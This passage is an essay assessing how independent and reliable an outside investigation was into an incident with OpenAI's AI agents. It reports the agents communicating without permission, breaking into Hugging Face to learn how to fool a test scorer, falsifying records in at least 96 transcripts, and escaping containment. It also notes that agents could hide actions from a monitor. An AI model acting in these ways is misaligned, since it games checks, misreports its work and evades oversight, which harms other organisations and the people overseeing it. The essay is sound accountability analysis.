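The most revealing passage about independence is in a footnote, where the investigators write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from sharing information about misaligned behaviour. They knew their report might make developers less willing to let outsiders investigate the next serious incident. They admit that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

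The Yellow Book would classify the desire to protect METR's access as a self-interest threat. The desire for developers to keep inviting investigators is more public-spirited, since outsiders will learn less if the next incident stays secret. But both motives give investigators a reason to write a report that OpenAI can tolerate, and readers cannot tell which sentences they affected.

A judgement call can mislead readers without making any claim false. Suppose a draft had opened by saying that the team could not investigate two months of earlier misbehaviour, and the final version had moved this to page 20. Every sentence would still be true, but anyone who read only the summary would get a different impression. The investigators put their main exclusions on the first page of the text, but they may have made smaller choices elsewhere that mislead in this way.

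Their assurance about the conclusions is credible but limited. An author can compare two drafts and see whether a claim was removed, but it is much harder for her to know whether concern for a relationship led her to accept an answer too soon. Even so, it would be unreasonable to trust this report less than one by an evaluator who had the same worries and didn't disclose them.

### What OpenAI could remove

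OpenAI's right to redact was narrower than the approval clause METR (2025) had accepted for its review of the gpt-oss experiments, which covered the whole text. But most of the new findings about the Hugging Face attack rested on non-public records, so OpenAI could in principle have removed almost any of them.

The investigators had two protections. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language. They also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes a redaction. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the investigators would have had to change that statement, which would have warned readers.

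The statement is useful, but it covers only what the investigators considered important to their own conclusions, so OpenAI could still have removed other material. It also doesn't cover changes of emphasis that followed OpenAI's comments. OpenAI did remove some context about how it trained and used the main model, a redaction marked in the text. A reader who wants to know why the model behaved as it did might care most about that context. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the investigators paraphrased others.

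### People, organisation and terms

The three investigators were well qualified. METR had documented 44 incidents of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and it had already worked out which questions to ask in such an investigation.

The investigators' personal independence is harder to judge, because the disclosures at the front of the report cover payment, access and redactions but not shares, former jobs or friendships. METR's conflict policy would now require it to disclose such ties if they created a conflict it could not remove. The only personal arrangement the disclosures mention is Greenblatt's contract with METR. METR's chief executive has disclosed her own past at OpenAI, but she was not one of the three investigators. It would be wrong to conclude from the disclosures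 either that the investigators have unmentioned ties or that they have none.

Their convictions could also have made them too harsh, because an incident in which hundreds of agents cooperated against instructions supports METR's warnings about losing control of AI. Readers should therefore look for exaggeration as well as leniency. The investigators seem to have looked for exaggeration too, since they warn that their AI tools may have made the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

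As an organisation, METR depended more on OpenAI's goodwill than on its money. The $400,000 of credits paid for analysing OpenAI's own records and equal less than 1 per cent of METR's recent funding commitments. The prospect of future invitations, a concern raised in footnote 5, is a more serious tie.

METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a separate project, testing its system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The team investigating the Hugging Face incident made its first two visits during those weeks. Its report could have damaged a relationship that both organisations were using for other work. Redwood's involvement therefore added expertise but little independence from OpenAI.

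The other project's evaluators reported an unflattering result in October, finding that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor. But they published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The Hugging Face team had secured better terms on that point.

The terms were still the weakest part of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, could reject any question, selected the first records and could remove findings that relied on its secrets. Under the Yellow Book, limits like these would count as undue influence if they were unreasonable, though OpenAI had good reasons for some of them.

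### The dispute over independence

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators get only days to read the records. The comparison is fair about the short time, but it overstates the loss of evidence, because OpenAI says it encrypted the main model rather than deleting it. A later investigation might still be able to use the model.

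Some online commenters also thought the team was far too small and could not explain the attack without studying the earlier behaviour that led to it. Others said OpenAI had kept editorial control and could punish an unwelcome report by never inviting METR again, while still taking credit for being open. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they could not get records from when the agents first began to coordinate.

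The objection about scope became stronger in September. Fortune reported on activity by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, which OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited nearly 20,000 discovered posts as a sign that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. The office also raised the possibility that OpenAI had limited the audit. None of this contradicts the investigators, who had said plainly that they were not studying the whole operation, but readers who took their report as the full account were wrong.

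The best reply to the critics is that the public learned a great deal. In July, OpenAI had said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues, who were outsiders, concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This explanation was no more favorable to OpenAI. According to Platformer, alarmed reactions began circulating within hours of publication, and people were soon discussing whether lawmakers should act faster to control the pace of AI development.

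OpenAI also allowed the team to publish its account of the limits. The critics took many of their facts from that account, including the missing model, the free credits and the fixed questions. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had invited the researchers into its offices. METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The team put "brief" in the title of its report.

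This is a good defence of the decision to take part, since the public would probably have had only OpenAI's version that August if the three had refused. It is a weaker defence of calling the investigation "independent", because a report can criticise AI agents severely without criticising the people responsible for them. None of the seven questions covered which managers approved the test, who ignored a warning, or why nobody stopped the agents sooner. The Columbia board could criticise NASA's managers because its charter let it look for causes beyond the foam, but Wijk and colleagues could not have written the equivalent chapter about OpenAI.

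The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent. Sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts with outsiders does set a good precedent, but the exercise would be a bad one if other developers concluded from it that they may choose the dates and still describe the result as independent.

### The AI that did most of the reading

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word), so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. A human assistant who had taken part in the events would fail any test of independence, and a similar worry about the model is reasonable.

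The investigators had some evidence that the AI analysis was unreliable. Wijk called it "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have been too critical. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that the outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team found no case of the model lying to them, but said they might have missed one.

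The investigators checked samples by hand and improved their instructions, but the tool still missed important evidence. An early search for deception did not find the falsified records. A later, more specific search found them in 96 transcripts, but the investigators know it missed at least one more.

### Which findings to trust

These errors matter more when a search finds nothing. A person can check a falsified record by opening the transcript, but when the search finds no such record, the reader has to trust that it would have found one if it existed.

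| Finding | Main evidence | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Over a thousand agents communicated without permission, and hundreds joined the attack | The message board, the transcripts and OpenAI's own admissions | Reliable, but the exact numbers are estimates |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records | An AI search, with examples in the report | Reliable as a minimum |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Their written reasoning, mostly found by AI | Probably right, but needs confirmation |
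| Agents very rarely tried to hide from humans | AI searches that found a few weak examples | Needs confirmation |
| Impossible tasks in the test encouraged cheating | The agents' reasoning and the test's known flaws | Plausible, but needs an experiment |

The first finding is the safest to accept because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it. The report itself is a better source for the numbers than some press accounts, which are less precise. For example, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of agents on the message board.

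The fourth finding deserves the most caution because it is reassuring, it rests on a lack of evidence, and the tool used for the search tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The investigators say that their scans can't rule out stronger examples. Before anyone uses this finding to argue that the agents were not trying to deceive people, a different model should repeat the search, and humans should read a random sample of transcripts in full.

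The fifth finding answers the question that OpenAI added. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to attack in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks had a reason to look for ways to cheat. This is useful, but it also shifts some attention from OpenAI's agents to a test that other people built. The team could not use the main model for an experiment comparing agents given only solvable tasks with agents given some impossible ones.

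### The questions the terms ruled out

The investigation did not cover why the agents came to behave this way, whether their conduct was part of a broader pattern, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's July proposal included all three questions, but OpenAI's terms excluded them.

The terms also excluded OpenAI's own conduct, so the investigators had no authority to examine its safeguards, its response or its plans for repair. They could not study the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the company's account of agents using a secret forum throughout May and June. Staff noticed an escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again unnoticed two days later. A customer or regulator would probably most like to know whether this was bad luck or negligence.

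OpenAI covered more of this period in a technical report published the same day. The outside team had not seen that report and did not check its claims. Because the two reports came out together, a hurried reader could easily assume that METR had approved both.

### What would have made the largest difference

The most valuable change would have been to give the investigators the right to follow the evidence beyond the agreed dates and questions. They could have started with the week of the attack, then asked for the records from May and June once they knew how much coordination there had been. OpenAI could have objected for reasons of security or cost, and someone outside the company would have decided the dispute. To avoid a long delay, the team could have published the basic facts in August and the causes later.

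The next most useful change would have been to give OpenAI less control over the text. OpenAI needed the right to remove only trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses. Its later agreement with Apollo at least forbids redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A neutral reader could also have compared the draft of 19 August, before OpenAI's last two rounds of changes, with the published version and told the public whether the changes in emphasis and tone mattered. The investigators could not credibly do this themselves in footnote 5.

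The most important addition to the team would have been a reviewer whose employer would never want another invitation from OpenAI. With technical help, an experienced accident investigator could have rechecked some of the reassuring findings. The reviewer should have used a model from another developer or, if OpenAI feared a leak, an openly available model running on the company's premises.

Access to the main model would have helped the investigators explain the causes, but it would also have been the riskiest change. The model had just taken part in an attack on another company, so OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to it. A short series of tests on computers with no outside connection might have been safe enough, though preparing them could have taken longer than the whole investigation.

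The investigators should have given readers a declaration of their personal ties. This would have been the easiest improvement to make, but it would probably have changed the findings least, because three investigators with no ties to OpenAI would have had the same dates, the same missing model and the same redactions.
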